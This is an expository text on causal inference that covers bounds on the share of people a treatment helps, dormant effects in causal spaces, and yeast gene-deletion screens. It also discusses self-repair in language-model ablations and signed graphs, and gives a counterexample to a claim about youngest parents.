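Let Y = 1 be the good outcome. Let h be the share of people whom X helps ($Y_1 = 1$ and $Y_0 = 0$), g the share whom X harms, a the share who do well either way, and b the share who do badly either way.

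1. Half of the population does well at X = 1, so a + h = 1/2.
2. Half does well at X = 0, so a + g = 1/2. Therefore g = h, and X harms exactly as many people as it helps.
3. The four shares sum to 1, so a = b = 1/2 − h.
4. No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 1/2.

The general bounds from a trial are

$$\max\big[0,\; P(Y_1=1) - P(Y_0=1)\big] \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min\big[P(Y_1=1),\; P(Y_0=0)\big].$$

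Trial data alone cannot narrow these bounds. In the example, h is 0 in the model Y := N and 1/2 in the exclusive-or model. If 40% of people follow the exclusive-or equation and 60% follow Y := N, h is 0.2 and the trial results are still the same.

We can determine h if we assume that X never harms anyone, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Under this assumption, h equals the difference between the two probabilities. That difference is zero here, so X would help nobody. But the trial provides no support for the assumption, because its data are equally consistent with X harming half of the population.

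Combining a trial with observations of what people choose for themselves can narrow the bounds. Suppose that half of the people choose X = 1, and that 80% of those who choose each option do well. The trial shows that only 50% would do well if everyone had X = 0. Letting people choose instead changes X only for those who choose X = 1, and it raises the share who do well from 50% to 80%, so X must help the extra 30%. The share helped is now between 0.3 and 0.5. People in this example evidently know something about their own N, so a causal graph should include whatever they know as a common cause of X and Y.

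The bounds matter when somebody wants to know whether X caused a particular person's outcome. Suppose that Y = 1 now means getting a disease, and that the exposed and unexposed groups have the same 50% risk. For an exposed person who is ill, the probability that they would have been healthy without the exposure could be anything from 0 to 1. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required the exposure to more than double the risk, which is a relative risk above 2. Without confounding, this guarantees that the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the illness. But that can also be true when the relative risk is lower. In the exclusive-or model the relative risk is 1, yet every exposed person who is ill would have been healthy without the exposure.

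### Measuring the trait behind the noise

If N is a trait that exists before treatment, researchers can detect the effect by measuring N. Changing X from 0 to 1 raises the probability of a good outcome from 0 to 1 among people with N = 0, and lowers it from 1 to 0 among people with N = 1.

An imperfect measurement of N also narrows the bounds. Suppose a blood test divides the population into two equal groups, with N = 0 for 90% of people in the first and 10% in the second. Setting X to 1 rather than 0 raises the probability of a good outcome from 0.1 to 0.9 in the first group and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1 in the second. The bounds within each group imply that X helps 80% to 90% of the first and at most 10% of the second. The share helped in the whole population is then between 0.4 and 0.5, rather than between 0 and 0.5 without the test. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*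 (Kuroki, 2012) uses measured traits to tighten the bounds in this way, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so with incomplete knowledge of the causal graph.

A lung cancer trial provides a real example of opposite effects in two groups. Mok and colleagues (2009), in *Gefitinib or Carboplatin–Paclitaxel in Pulmonary Adenocarcinoma*, compared the drug gefitinib with chemotherapy in 1,217 patients in East Asia. The median time until the cancer progressed or the patient died was 5.7 months with gefitinib and 5.8 months with chemotherapy. These medians conceal a large difference between patients whose tumours had a mutation in the gene for EGFR, the protein that gefitinib blocks, and patients whose tumours did not:

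| Patients | Number | Rate of progression or death on gefitinib, relative to chemotherapy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the mutation | 261 | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| Without the mutation | 176 | 2.85 | 2.05 to 3.98 |

Gefitinib did have a total effect in this trial. After a year, about 25% of patients on gefitinib were alive without progression, compared with 7% on chemotherapy, so the distributions differed even though the medians hardly did. The researchers knew the mutation status of only 36% of the patients, who may not have been typical of the rest. Each ratio also summarises a comparison that changed over time. And because the control group received chemotherapy, gefitinib may have been less effective than chemotherapy for patients without the mutation, rather than worse than no treatment.

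Chance is an unlikely explanation here, since the intervals are far apart and the drug acts on that protein, but it is a much better explanation for many other subgroup results. In ISIS-2, a 1988 trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks, aspirin substantially reduced deaths overall, but patients born under Gemini or Libra did slightly worse on aspirin than on placebo. The ISIS-2 report presented this as a warning against trusting subgroup results. If researchers divide patients in enough ways, some subgroups will appear to respond in opposite directions even if everyone responds alike.

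### Whether X is a cause

In the exclusive-or model, X is a cause of Y if causes are defined by their effects on individuals, but not if they are defined by their effects on distributions. The choice of definition affects what a missing arrow in a graph means.

Robins and Richardson (2010) describe both conventions in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*. In models based on potential outcomes such as $Y_0$ and $Y_1$, a missing arrow from X to Y means that X has no direct effect on any subject, so the graph of the exclusive-or model must include the arrow. An agnostic causal model, as they call it, specifies only distributions under interventions and leaves open whether individual potential outcomes exist. Under this convention, a graph of the exclusive-or model containing only X and Y is correct without the arrow.

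Philip Dawid has long argued against relying on potential outcomes. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) presents his alternative, which compares the distributions of outcomes under different decisions. Someone deciding how to guess needs to know only that both guesses win half the time. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid complains that people often confuse hypotheticals with counterfactuals. "Will I win if I guess heads?" is a hypothetical and calls for a forecast. "Would I have won if I had guessed tails?" is a counterfactual, because it concerns an alternative to what has already happened.

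*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) adds that fixed potential outcomes make sense only if the present state of the universe fully determines its future. Even then, it is hard to allow for conditions that arise after the treatment. For example, if the coin toss comes after the guess, saying that the player would have won by guessing tails assumes that the coin would have landed the same way. The structural equations include this assumption, because X does not appear in the equation for N.

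In *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Ding accepts half of Dawid's criticism. Claims about the distribution of $Y_1$ or of $Y_0$ are not metaphysical, because data can refute them. But nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so data can refute a claim about their joint distribution only if it conflicts with their separate distributions. The exclusive-or model and Y := N differ only in the joint distribution of $Y_0$ and $Y_1$, so Ding thinks Dawid's criticism applies to the difference between them.

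Defenders of counterfactuals have several replies. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) argues that we must analyse counterfactuals to find out which are testable and what further assumptions would make the others testable. In a linear model, for example, data can settle every counterfactual question. This is a good reason not to reject all counterfactuals, but it doesn't help with the coin, where linearity is in doubt. Robins and Richardson point out that claims about interventions are not always testable either. The experiment may be unethical or impossible, and interpreting it requires assuming that the intervention changed nothing except its target.

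Researchers can use potential outcomes without accepting every assumption people make about them. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, use potential outcomes but agree with Dawid that the usual assumption of independent noise terms is untestable and stronger than most purposes require. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) keeps counterfactuals but drops the assumptions about the world that Dawid considers unwarranted.

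The strength of Dawid's objection depends on what N is. Peters and colleagues imagine a treatment that cures 99% of patients with an eye disease but blinds the 1% who have a rare condition. Without treatment, the 99% go blind and the 1% recover. If a treated patient goes blind, the model implies that they have the condition and would have recovered without treatment. A test for the condition could contradict the model, even if the result arrived too late to help the patient. The doctor still made the right decision given the information available.

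When N is a trait of this kind, the claim that X affects individuals is a prediction about what researchers will find once they can measure the trait. They can then add N to the graph, and both conventions will require an arrow from X to Y, because the distribution of Y depends on X at each value of N. If N is instead pure chance that arises after the treatment, there is nothing to measure beforehand, so choosing between the exclusive-or model and Y := N makes no difference to any decision about how to set X.

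## Effects that appear only under a second intervention

Measuring a hidden trait can reveal an effect that balances out across a population. Setting a second variable can reveal other hidden effects, even some that no measurement of individuals would uncover. Suppose a hospital takes its electricity from the mains (X = 1) unless the mains are off (X = 0), in which case a generator starts (M = 1). The lights are on (Y = 1) if either source is running:

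$$M := 1 - X, \qquad Y := \max(X, M).$$

| Intervention | M | Y |
|---|---|---|
| do(X:=1) | 0 | 1 |
| do(X:=0) | 1 | 1 |
| do(X:=1, M:=0) | 0 | 1 |
| do(X:=0, M:=0) | 0 | 0 |
| do(X:=0, M:=1) | 1 | 1 |

Setting X (the mains) alone never changes Y (the lights). If someone also disables the generator, Y equals X, so cutting the mains turns out the lights. X therefore has a dormant effect on Y. The example of the trainee assassin and the supervisor has the same equations.

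In the linear model with two cancelling paths, holding M at any constant revealed the effect of X. Here only M = 0 does so, because if the generator is kept running, the lights stay on with or without the mains. The generator also doesn't have to match the mains exactly to hide the effect. It could produce half or twice as much power, provided that is enough for the lights. But it must be reliable, because if it started only 95% of the time, cutting the mains would lower the probability that the lights are on from 1 to 0.95, and X would have a total effect.

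A dormant effect can exist without a second path. If the generator ran all the time, M's equation would be M := 1 and the graph would have no arrow from X to M. Cutting the mains would still make no difference until somebody turned the generator off.

### No effect, active effect and dormant effect

*A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives the definition of a dormant effect that later work uses. It starts from a "causal space" rather than a set of equations. A causal space consists of the distribution of all the variables when nobody intervenes, together with the distribution that results from each possible way of setting any group of variables to fixed values. The two axioms are that setting no variables leaves the distribution unchanged, and that a variable takes the value it is set to. Every structural causal model with an acyclic graph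 and independent noise determines exactly one causal space, because one can compute all these distributions from its equations.

Let A be an event that concerns Y, such as Y = 1, and let W be any group of variables other than X, including the empty group. In the notation of the do-operator, the three possibilities are:

- X has no effect on A if adding an intervention on X to any other intervention changes nothing: $P(A \mid do(X:=x, W:=w)) = P(A \mid do(W:=w))$ for every x, every W and every w.
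- X has an active effect on A if setting X alone changes the probability of A: $P(A \mid do(X:=x)) \neq P(A)$ for some x.
- X has a dormant effect on A if it has no active effect, but $P(A \mid do(X:=x, W:=w)) \neq P(A \mid do(W:=w))$ for some x, W and w.

An active effect is almost the same as a total effect, except that Park and colleagues compare each setting of X with the undisturbed system.

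Suppose the mains fail 1% of the time. The lights are always on without intervention, and intervening on the mains alone doesn't change that. Disabling the generator lowers the probability that the lights are on to 0.99, and cutting the mains as well lowers it to 0. The mains therefore have a dormant effect and the generator has an active one. If the mains never failed, disabling the generator alone would also make no difference, and both effects would be dormant.

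In that last case, neither intervention does anything alone, but together they turn out the lights. Two variables without active effects can thus have an active effect jointly. Park and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when both variables have no effect in the strict sense. The proof applies the definition twice:

$$P(A \mid do(X:=x, M:=m, W:=w)) = P(A \mid do(M:=m, W:=w)) = P(A \mid do(W:=w)).$$

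The first step holds because X has no effect, and the second holds because M has no effect. So if intervening jointly on two variables changes the outcome, at least one of them has an effect of its own, either active or dormant.

The definitions also separate some of the earlier examples of a directed path without a total effect:

| Example | Variables in the model | Effect of X on Y |
|---|---|---|
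| Drug whose two paths cancel | Dose, hormone, blood pressure | Dormant |
| The same drug | Dose, blood pressure | None |
| Lamp switch and light sensor | Setting, brightness, reading | None |
| Guess about a fair coin | Guess, coin, win | Dormant |
| The same guess, with the coin as noise | Guess, win | None |
| Mains and generator | Mains, generator, lights | Dormant |

The lamp is the most surprising case because the switch has no effect on the reading, not even a dormant one. In general, if the only path from X to Y goes through M and the model contains no other variables, X's effect on Y is either active or absent.

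A dormant effect does require a directed path, since setting further variables only deletes arrows.

### Why the verdict depends on the model

*Counterfactual Spaces* illustrates the definitions with three variables, each 0 or 1. When nobody intervenes, all eight combinations of values are equally likely. With the letters changed, the probability that Y = 0 is as follows:

| Intervention | P(Y = 0) |
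|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| do(X:=0) | 1/2 |
| do(X:=1) | 1/2 |
| do(M:=0) | 1/4 |
| do(X:=0, M:=0) | 1/8 |

M has an active effect because setting it to 0 changes the probability from 1/2 to 1/4. X has no active effect, since setting it to either value leaves the probability at 1/2. But when M is set to 0, setting X to 0 as well lowers the probability from 1/4 to 1/8. We compare 1/8 with 1/4 rather than 1/2 because the drop from 1/2 includes the effect of M.

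These numbers could not come from structural equations for X, M and Y alone with independent noise terms. When M happens to be 0, Y is 0 half the time, but when M is set to 0, Y is 0 a quarter of the time. A structural causal model would need another variable, such as a common cause of M and Y, to produce this gap. A causal space needs no extra variable because it specifies the distribution under each intervention directly.

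Suppose a researcher leaves M out of the model. M still exists and behaves as usual, but the model allows interventions only on X and Y. The two rows of the table that set M disappear, and X now has no effect on Y. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) makes the same point with a linear model in which two paths cancel, as in the drug example.

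Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, show which conclusions about effects still hold when one adds variables to a model or leaves some out. An active effect stays active in both cases. A dormant effect remains an effect when one adds variables, but it can disappear when one leaves some out. A finding of no effect still holds when one leaves variables out, but adding variables can overturn it. A finding that X has no effect on Y is therefore established only for the variables in the model. In the hospital example, a visitor who doesn't know about the generator would reach a different conclusion about the mains than the engineers would.

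### Deleting one gene at a time

Geneticists have found many dormant effects in yeast. *The Yeast Deletion Collection* (Giaever and Nislow, 2014) reviews a library of more than 21,000 mutant strains, built between 1998 and 2002, that covers about 6,000 stretches of DNA that appear to code for proteins. The strains share the same genetic background, and each lacks exactly one of these stretches (*Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*). Comparing a mutant with the original strain therefore comes close to comparing two settings of a single variable.

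Most of these deletions seem to have little effect. Tong, Evangelista and colleagues report in *Systematic Genetic Analysis with Ordered Arrays of Yeast Deletion Mutants* that more than 80% of yeast's roughly 6,200 predicted genes are not essential for survival. They infer that something in the genome buffers the cell against the loss of a gene.

About 80% of yeast gene deletions have no obvious effect in rich medium, which supplies plenty of nutrients. Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008), in *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, tested whether these genes matter in other conditions. They ran 1,144 assays that exposed deletion strains, which lacked one or both copies of a gene, to chemicals or environmental stress and measured how well each strain grew. They found that 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition.

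Here the growth medium is the second variable. Deleting a gene with a dormant effect doesn't change growth in rich medium, but when a chemical is added, cells without the gene grow more slowly than cells with it. If about 20% of deletions have an obvious effect in rich medium and 3% have no effect in any condition, the remaining 77% appear to have dormant effects.

That figure is probably too high. A deletion that slows growth by half a percent in rich medium has no "obvious" consequence, but it still has a small effect there. And with so many assays, some deletions will appear to matter by chance. If each assay had a 0.1% chance of a false positive, about 68% of inert deletions would still show an effect in at least one of 1,144 independent assays. The reliability of the 97% therefore depends on the cut-off for counting a change in growth as real. Even so, it would be a mistake to conclude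 from growth in rich medium that most yeast genes do nothing.

A later screen of fission yeast, a distantly related species, had similar results. *Broad functional profiling of fission yeast proteins using phenomics and machine learning* reports on 3,509 strains, each missing a gene that the cell can survive without. The researchers measured colony size in 131 conditions, including different nutrients, drugs and heavy metals. They recorded 103,520 effects across 3,492 of the mutants, or about 30 per mutant. Some conditions combined two stresses, because a combination can reveal effects that neither stress reveals alone.

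### Deleting two genes

Changing the medium alters many things in a cell at once. Deleting a second gene is a more precise test. Tong and colleagues developed a systematic way to do this. They cross a strain carrying one mutation with an array of about 4,700 deletion strains, then look for double mutants that cannot survive. If both single mutants survive but the double mutant dies, the two genes probably have related functions.

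Costanzo and colleagues (2016) extended this approach to almost the whole genome in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. They analysed about 23 million double mutants, covering about 90% of yeast genes, and found roughly 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones. An interaction is a departure from the growth one would expect if the two mutations acted separately. Write $f_A$ and $f_B$ for the growth of the single mutants and $f_{AB}$ for that of the double mutant, each as a fraction of normal growth. The interaction score is

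$$\varepsilon = f_{AB} - f_A f_B.$$

A negative score means that the double mutant grows worse than expected, and a positive score means that it grows better. If deleting gene A alone has no effect, then $f_A = 1$ and the score becomes $f_{AB} - f_B$. This difference compares deleting both genes with deleting only B, which is the comparison that defines a dormant effect. For example, if $f_A = 1$, $f_B = 0.9$ and $f_{AB} = 0.6$, deleting A does nothing in an otherwise normal cell but reduces growth by a third in a cell that already lacks B.

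However, not all of the 550,000 negative interactions are dormant effects. With $f_A = 0.8$, $f_B = 0.7$ and $f_{AB} = 0.4$, for example, the score is −0.16, even though each deletion already has a large effect alone. A count of dormant effects would include only the pairs in which at least one deletion makes no difference on its own.

At the usual 5% significance level, 23 million tests would produce more than a million false positives even if there were no interactions. Costanzo and colleagues therefore suggest different thresholds for different purposes. The intermediate threshold also requires a score below −0.08 or above 0.08, and the strictest requires a score below −0.12 or above 0.16.

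A chemical can sometimes take the place of the second deletion. *Chemical-genetic profile analysis of five inhibitory compounds in yeast* explains that when a redundant pathway makes up for the loss of a gene, a chemical that blocks that pathway causes a "double hit" and slows growth. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* compares the two methods across the deletion collection, using the number of conditions that impair each strain's growth and the proportion of second mutations that make the strain sick or kill it. As the title states, genes that protect the cell against one kind of disturbance tend to protect it against the others.

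### What a null knockout result means

A knockout experiment deletes a gene, and its result is null if nothing visibly changes. A knockout can give a null result for several reasons, even if the gene does a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that genes A and B both make a substance the cell needs. A makes 10 units and B makes 2, but B makes 6 if A is missing. The cell needs 5 units to grow normally in rich medium and 8 under stress.

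| Strain | Supply | Rich medium | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both genes intact | 12 | Normal | Normal |
| A deleted | 6 | Normal | Impaired |
| B deleted | 10 | Normal | Normal |
| A deleted, B held at 2 | 2 | Impaired | Impaired |
| Both deleted | 0 | None | None |

The rise in B's output is an example of genetic compensation, in which the cell responds to the loss of one gene by changing the activity of others. The rise only has to keep the supply above 5, not restore it to the original 12. If B had always made 6 units, deleting A would have had the same result in rich medium, but this would be redundancy rather than compensation because B's output would not have changed. A biologist could tell the two apart by measuring B's output before and after deleting A.

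Under stress, B still works at its increased rate, and deleting A has an effect only because the cell needs more than B provides. The same gene can therefore have an effect in another condition and in a double mutant for different reasons, and neither result alone identifies the backup.

The null result for A in rich medium shows that a cell can grow without A once it has had time to adjust. It doesn't show that A is inactive, since A normally makes 10 of the 12 units, or that a drug against A's protein would be harmless. A drug that worked within minutes could leave the cell with 2 units until B's output rose, and a patient with a defective copy of B would have no backup.

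However, some null results do mean that the gene has no effect. Anyone could defend a favoured gene by claiming that an unknown backup masks its effect, so that claim needs separate evidence: a change in B's activity, a defect when B is also missing, or a temporary defect when A is suddenly blocked.

### Self-repair in neural networks

The backup in a cell may be a gene that nobody has thought of. Researchers have run into the same problem in artificial neural networks, even though they know every equation and can set any internal value. Most language models consist of a series of layers whose components each add numbers to a running total, which a final step converts into a score for each possible next word. Each component therefore has a direct path to the output, as well as paths through later components that take the total as input.

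To calculate a component's direct effect, a researcher removes its contribution while holding all later components at their original values. This is the natural direct effect from the contraceptive pill example, but here the researcher can carry out the intervention. To calculate the total effect, the researcher removes the contribution and lets the later components respond. Suppose a component adds 3 to the score of the correct word. If the later components respond to its removal by adding 2 more than before, the score falls by only 1. If they added 3 more, the score would not change, and the component's effect on it would be dormant.

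McGrath and colleagues (2023) reported such compensation in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of how a language model recalls facts. When they disabled one attention layer, which moves information between words, another layer often made up for part of the loss. Some later layers that normally lowered the leading answer's score also lowered it less when that answer was already weaker. The compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random and so encourages backups.

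Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in models of several families and sizes. Self-repair occurred on ordinary text too, but it was incomplete and varied widely between passages. Sometimes it left the correct word with a higher score than before the removal.

Part of the repair came from a step that rescales the running total just before the output, which could restore up to 30% of the direct effect. Suppose the contributions to the correct word add up to 30 and the network divides them by the overall size of the total, which is 10, giving a score of 3. Removing a component that contributed 3 would lower the score to 2.7 if the divisor stayed the same. But the removal also makes the total smaller. If its size falls to 9.7, the score is 27/9.7, or about 2.78, so more than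 a quarter of the loss is recovered without any part of the network acting as a backup.

Most of these results concern active effects that are smaller than expected. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) considers effects that vanish. If two components are each sufficient for an output, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will miss both.

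### The number of combinations

One can look for such effects by intervening on several variables at once, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Showing that X has no effect on Y in the sense of Park and colleagues requires checking every group of other variables, and n other variables form $2^n$ groups. There are even more interventions than groups, because each variable in a group can take several values. In a model with ten two-valued variables, each of the eight other than X and Y can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, which gives $3^8$ = 6,561 combinations. With twenty variables there are about 387 million.

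Six thousand yeast genes give about 18 million possible pairs of deletions, which a very large project could test. They also give about 36 billion triples, more than 1,500 times the number of double mutants that Costanzo and colleagues analysed. Even without the triples, testing every pair in each of the 131 conditions of the fission yeast screen would take about 2.4 billion tests.

Disabling two variables at a time can still miss an effect. If three genes can each do a job alone, the cell stays healthy after every single and double deletion, and only the triple deletion shows that any of them matters. With k backups, the effect appears only when all k are disabled along with the original. Experiments that disable at most a fixed number of variables therefore cannot rule out a dormant effect unless something else limits the number of possible backups.

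Knowing the graph can shorten the search. Variables with no directed path to Y cannot hide an effect on it, so there is no need to intervene on them. If the graph is unknown, one joint intervention can prove that X has an effect, but proving that X has no effect may require trying every joint intervention.

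## Conditions under which a directed path guarantees an effect

Someone who knows enough about the equations does not have to search through joint interventions. Under several conditions, any intervention on an ancestor of a variable changes that variable's distribution, provided nobody intervenes further along the path. Each condition rules out particular ways for an effect to vanish. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), a review of methods for inferring causal graphs, states that any such intervention "has an effect on the distribution" of the variable, but the drug and the lamp switch show that this is false in general.

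### Linear equations with one directed path

In a linear model, the total effect of X on Y is found by multiplying the coefficients along each directed path from X to Y and adding the products. If there is only one such path, no other path can cancel its effect. With coefficients of 2, −0.5 and 3 along X → M → W → Y, raising X by one unit changes every individual's Y by 2 × (−0.5) × 3 = −3, so the whole distribution of Y shifts by −3.

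A single path does not guarantee an effect if the model is nonlinear, as the lamp switch shows. In a linear model, several paths can cancel, as they do in the drug example. They still guarantee an effect if their products all have the same sign, since the sum then cannot be zero.

A guaranteed effect is not the same as a guaranteed correlation, because a hidden common cause of X and Y can mask the effect in observational data. Peña (2020), in *Factorization of the Partial Covariance in Singly-Connected Path Diagrams*, considers linear models in which at most one path of any kind connects two variables, which leaves no room for such a common cause. In these models, adjusting for other variables can distort the estimated size of an effect but cannot reverse its sign. For example, let

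$$M := X + N_M, \qquad Y := M + N_Y, \qquad W := M + N_W,$$

where X and the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The effect of X on Y is 1. A researcher who adjusts for W will estimate it as 0.5, which is wrong but still positive.

### Strictly increasing equations

Linearity is a strong assumption, and a directed path can guarantee an effect without it. Suppose the equation for each descendant of X is strictly increasing in each parent, so raising one parent while holding the others and the noise fixed always raises the descendant's value. Then raising X raises Y for every individual.

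1. Fix an individual's noise terms and raise X from x to x′. Variables that are not descendants of X keep their values.
2. Go through the descendants of X in order, parents before children. Each has at least one parent that has risen (X itself, for the first) and none that has fallen, so it rises.
3. Y is one of these descendants, so it rises.

It remains to show that the distribution of Y changes. Write $Y_x$ and $Y_{x'}$ for an individual's outcomes at the two settings. Since nobody's outcome falls, for any threshold q

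$$P(Y_{x'} > q) = P(Y_x > q) + P(Y_x \le q < Y_{x'}).$$

For each individual, some rational number q lies between the two outcomes. There are only countably many rational numbers, so the last term must be positive for at least one q. The probability that the outcome exceeds that q therefore differs between the two settings.

The proof does not require independent noise terms, so the result holds even with hidden common causes. But the condition suits quantities such as pressure or income better than yes-or-no outcomes. A two-valued Y cannot be strictly increasing in two parents, because raising one parent and then the other would require three different values of Y.

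### Weakly increasing equations

An equation is weakly increasing in a parent if raising that parent never lowers the result but may leave it unchanged. Many equations with two-valued variables are weakly increasing. For such equations, the argument above shows only that raising X never lowers anyone's Y.

This rules out opposite effects on different individuals. By the threshold formula, the distribution of Y stays the same only if the share of people whose Y changes is zero. The sharp, distributional and average nulls are therefore equivalent (if the means exist), so a trial with no difference at all in the average of Y would also show that X affected practically nobody.

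Weakly increasing equations still allow an insensitive chain. The lamp's brightness never falls when someone turns the switch up, and the sensor's reading never falls when the brightness rises, yet the switch has no effect on the reading. They also allow a backup, such as a hospital generator, that runs all the time. But they exclude a generator that starts only when the mains fail, because its equation, M := 1 − X, is decreasing.

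### Signed graphs

Researchers often know whether each cause raises or lowers its effect, but not the equations. A signed graph records this by marking each arrow with a plus or a minus.

A plus has two common definitions. *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs* (2009) defines a positive monotonic effect as one where the equation is weakly increasing in the parent for all values of the other parents and the noise. It describes this as somewhat stronger than the influence in Michael Wellman's qualitative probabilistic networks, which concerns distributions rather than individuals. *Causal Diagrams*, a guide for epidemiologists, also defines a plus in terms of distributions. Raising the parent must shift the distribution of the outcome upwards or leave it unchanged, whatever the values of the other parents. An upward shift means that the probability of exceeding a threshold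 rises for at least one threshold and falls for none.

The two definitions disagree about the exclusive-or model Y := X ⊕ N. If N is 1 with probability 0.4, raising X from 0 to 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from 0.4 to 0.6, so the arrow gets a plus under the distributional definition. It has no sign under the stricter definition because raising X lowers Y for the 40% of individuals with N = 1.

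The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows. A path has no sign if any of its arrows has none. When every directed path from X to Y is positive and the noise terms are independent, raising X cannot shift the distribution of Y downwards.

These rules require each arrow's sign to be defined by the whole distribution, not only the average. VanderWeele and Robins (2009) prove several results about monotonic effects in *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs* and give counterexamples under weaker conditions. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that X = 0 always gives M = 1, while X = 1 gives M = 2 in 80% of cases and M = 0 in the rest. Let Y equal 1 with probability 0, 0.8 or 1 when M is 0, 1 or 2. Changing X from 0 to 1 raises the average of M from 1 to 1.6, and raising M always raises the average of Y. Yet Y equals 1 with probability 0.8 at both settings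 of X. Under the distributional definition, the arrow from X to M has no sign, because changing X from 0 to 1 makes both high and low values of M more likely.

When one path is positive and another negative, the signs do not determine the direction of the total effect. The contraceptive pill has a positive arrow to thrombosis and a negative path through pregnancy. The pill raises the overall risk if pregnancy is unlikely enough and lowers it if pregnancy is likely enough, but the signed graph is the same in both cases.

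*Assessing statistical significance in causal graphs* describes a method for molecular biology that predicts the sign of an effect from the sign of the shortest directed path alone. This gives a prediction even when paths have opposite signs, but the prediction can be wrong. For example, it would predict that the pill increases thrombosis even among women whose overall risk the pill lowers.

The total effect may be zero even if every path is positive, as in the lamp example, where both arrows have a plus. To guarantee an effect, each plus must be strict, meaning that raising the parent always shifts the outcome's distribution upwards. If every arrow has a strict plus and the noise terms are independent, X has a total effect on each of its descendants.

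We can prove this by giving each individual an independent random percentile for each variable and setting the variable to the value at that percentile of its distribution given its parents. This may change what would have happened to particular individuals, but it doesn't change the distribution under any intervention. In the new model all the equations are weakly increasing, and at each arrow a rise in the parent raises the child for a positive share of percentiles. Because the percentiles are independent, a rise in the first variable on the path raises every later one, including Y, for a positive share of individuals. Nobody's Y falls, so the distribution of Y must change.

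This condition works for two-valued variables. Suppose X raises the probability that M = 1 from 0.2 to 0.7, and Y equals 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.3X + 0.4M. Then changing X from 0 to 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from 0.18 to 0.68.

The guarantee can fail without independence, as the earlier example of the reminder and the tablet shows. When illness, the hidden common cause, is left out of the graph, both arrows seem to have a strict plus, yet the reminder has no total effect on how many people are well. Once illness is included, the arrow from the reminder to the tablet no longer has a strict plus, because the reminder does not change how many ill people take the tablet.

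### The youngest parent

Choosing the right parent might remove the need to know the signs. Peters and colleagues call X a youngest parent of Y if X is a parent of Y and not an ancestor of any of Y's other parents. In the drug example, the hormone is a youngest parent of blood pressure, but the dose is not, because the dose affects the hormone.

In an appendix, they claim that causal minimality gives every youngest parent a total effect. This is true in linear models:

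1. Any directed path from X to Y other than the arrow itself would have to enter Y through another parent. X would then be an ancestor of that parent, which the definition forbids. The arrow is therefore the only directed path.
2. The total effect is the arrow's coefficient. If it were zero, Y would be independent of X given the other parents, and causal minimality would fail.

Without linearity, the claim is false. Let X and V be independent fair coin tosses with values 0 and 1, and let

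$$Y := X \oplus V \oplus N,$$

where N equals 1 with probability 0.1. Neither X nor V is an ancestor of the other, so both are youngest parents of Y. The probabilities that Y = 1 are as follows:

| | V = 0 | V = 1 | Average over V |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X:=0) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| do(X:=1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Causal minimality holds, because Y depends on X when V is fixed and on V when X is fixed. Every combination of values also has positive probability. But Y equals 1 half the time whether X is set to 0 or 1, so X has no total effect. Minimality guarantees that a parent makes a difference at some values of the other parents, but the total effect averages over those values, and here the differences cancel.

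Continuous variables do not rescue the claim. Let X and V be independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y have the conditional density

$$p(y \mid x, v) = \varphi(y)\left[1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(x)\tanh(v)\tanh(y)\right],$$

where φ is the density of the same normal distribution and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. This density is positive and continuous, and it depends on both x and v. But tanh(v) averages to zero, so Y has density φ whatever value someone gives X.

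Peters and colleagues maintain a public list of known mistakes in their book, which is where a correction to this step would appear.

### What minimality does guarantee

Setting X does change the joint distribution of Y and its other parents. This holds for every parent, youngest or not, if the noise terms are independent, causal minimality holds and every combination of values has positive probability. Let r stand for the values of the other parents. Then

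$$P(r, y \mid do(X:=x)) = P(r \mid do(X:=x))\; p(y \mid x, r).$$

If the left-hand side were the same for every x, summing over y would show that P(r | do(X:=x)) was the same too. Dividing the left-hand side by P(r | do(X:=x)) would then show that p(y | x, r) did not depend on x for any r, which contradicts minimality.

In the coin example, V and Y both equal 1 with probability 0.45 under do(X:=0) and 0.05 under do(X:=1). An experimenter who randomised X and recorded only Y would find no effect of X on Y, but one who also recorded V would find a difference of 80 percentage points at each value of V.

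If we also assume that the equations are weakly increasing, a parent X is guaranteed to have a total effect on its child Y. By minimality, raising X changes the distribution of Y at some values of the other parents, and some individuals have those values. Raising X therefore raises Y for some of them. Any change it causes in the other parents can only raise Y further, and nobody's Y falls. This argument covers only a single arrow. In a longer chain, such as X → M → Y, Y may not respond to the change that X makes in M.

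The false step appears in the proof of a proposition about experiments that randomise one variable at a time. The proposition concerns two models that satisfy causal minimality and have positive, continuous conditional densities. It states that if the models give the same joint distribution of all the variables whenever any single variable is randomised, they give the same distribution under every intervention. The proposition is still true for two or more variables, and a different proof does not use the youngest parent.

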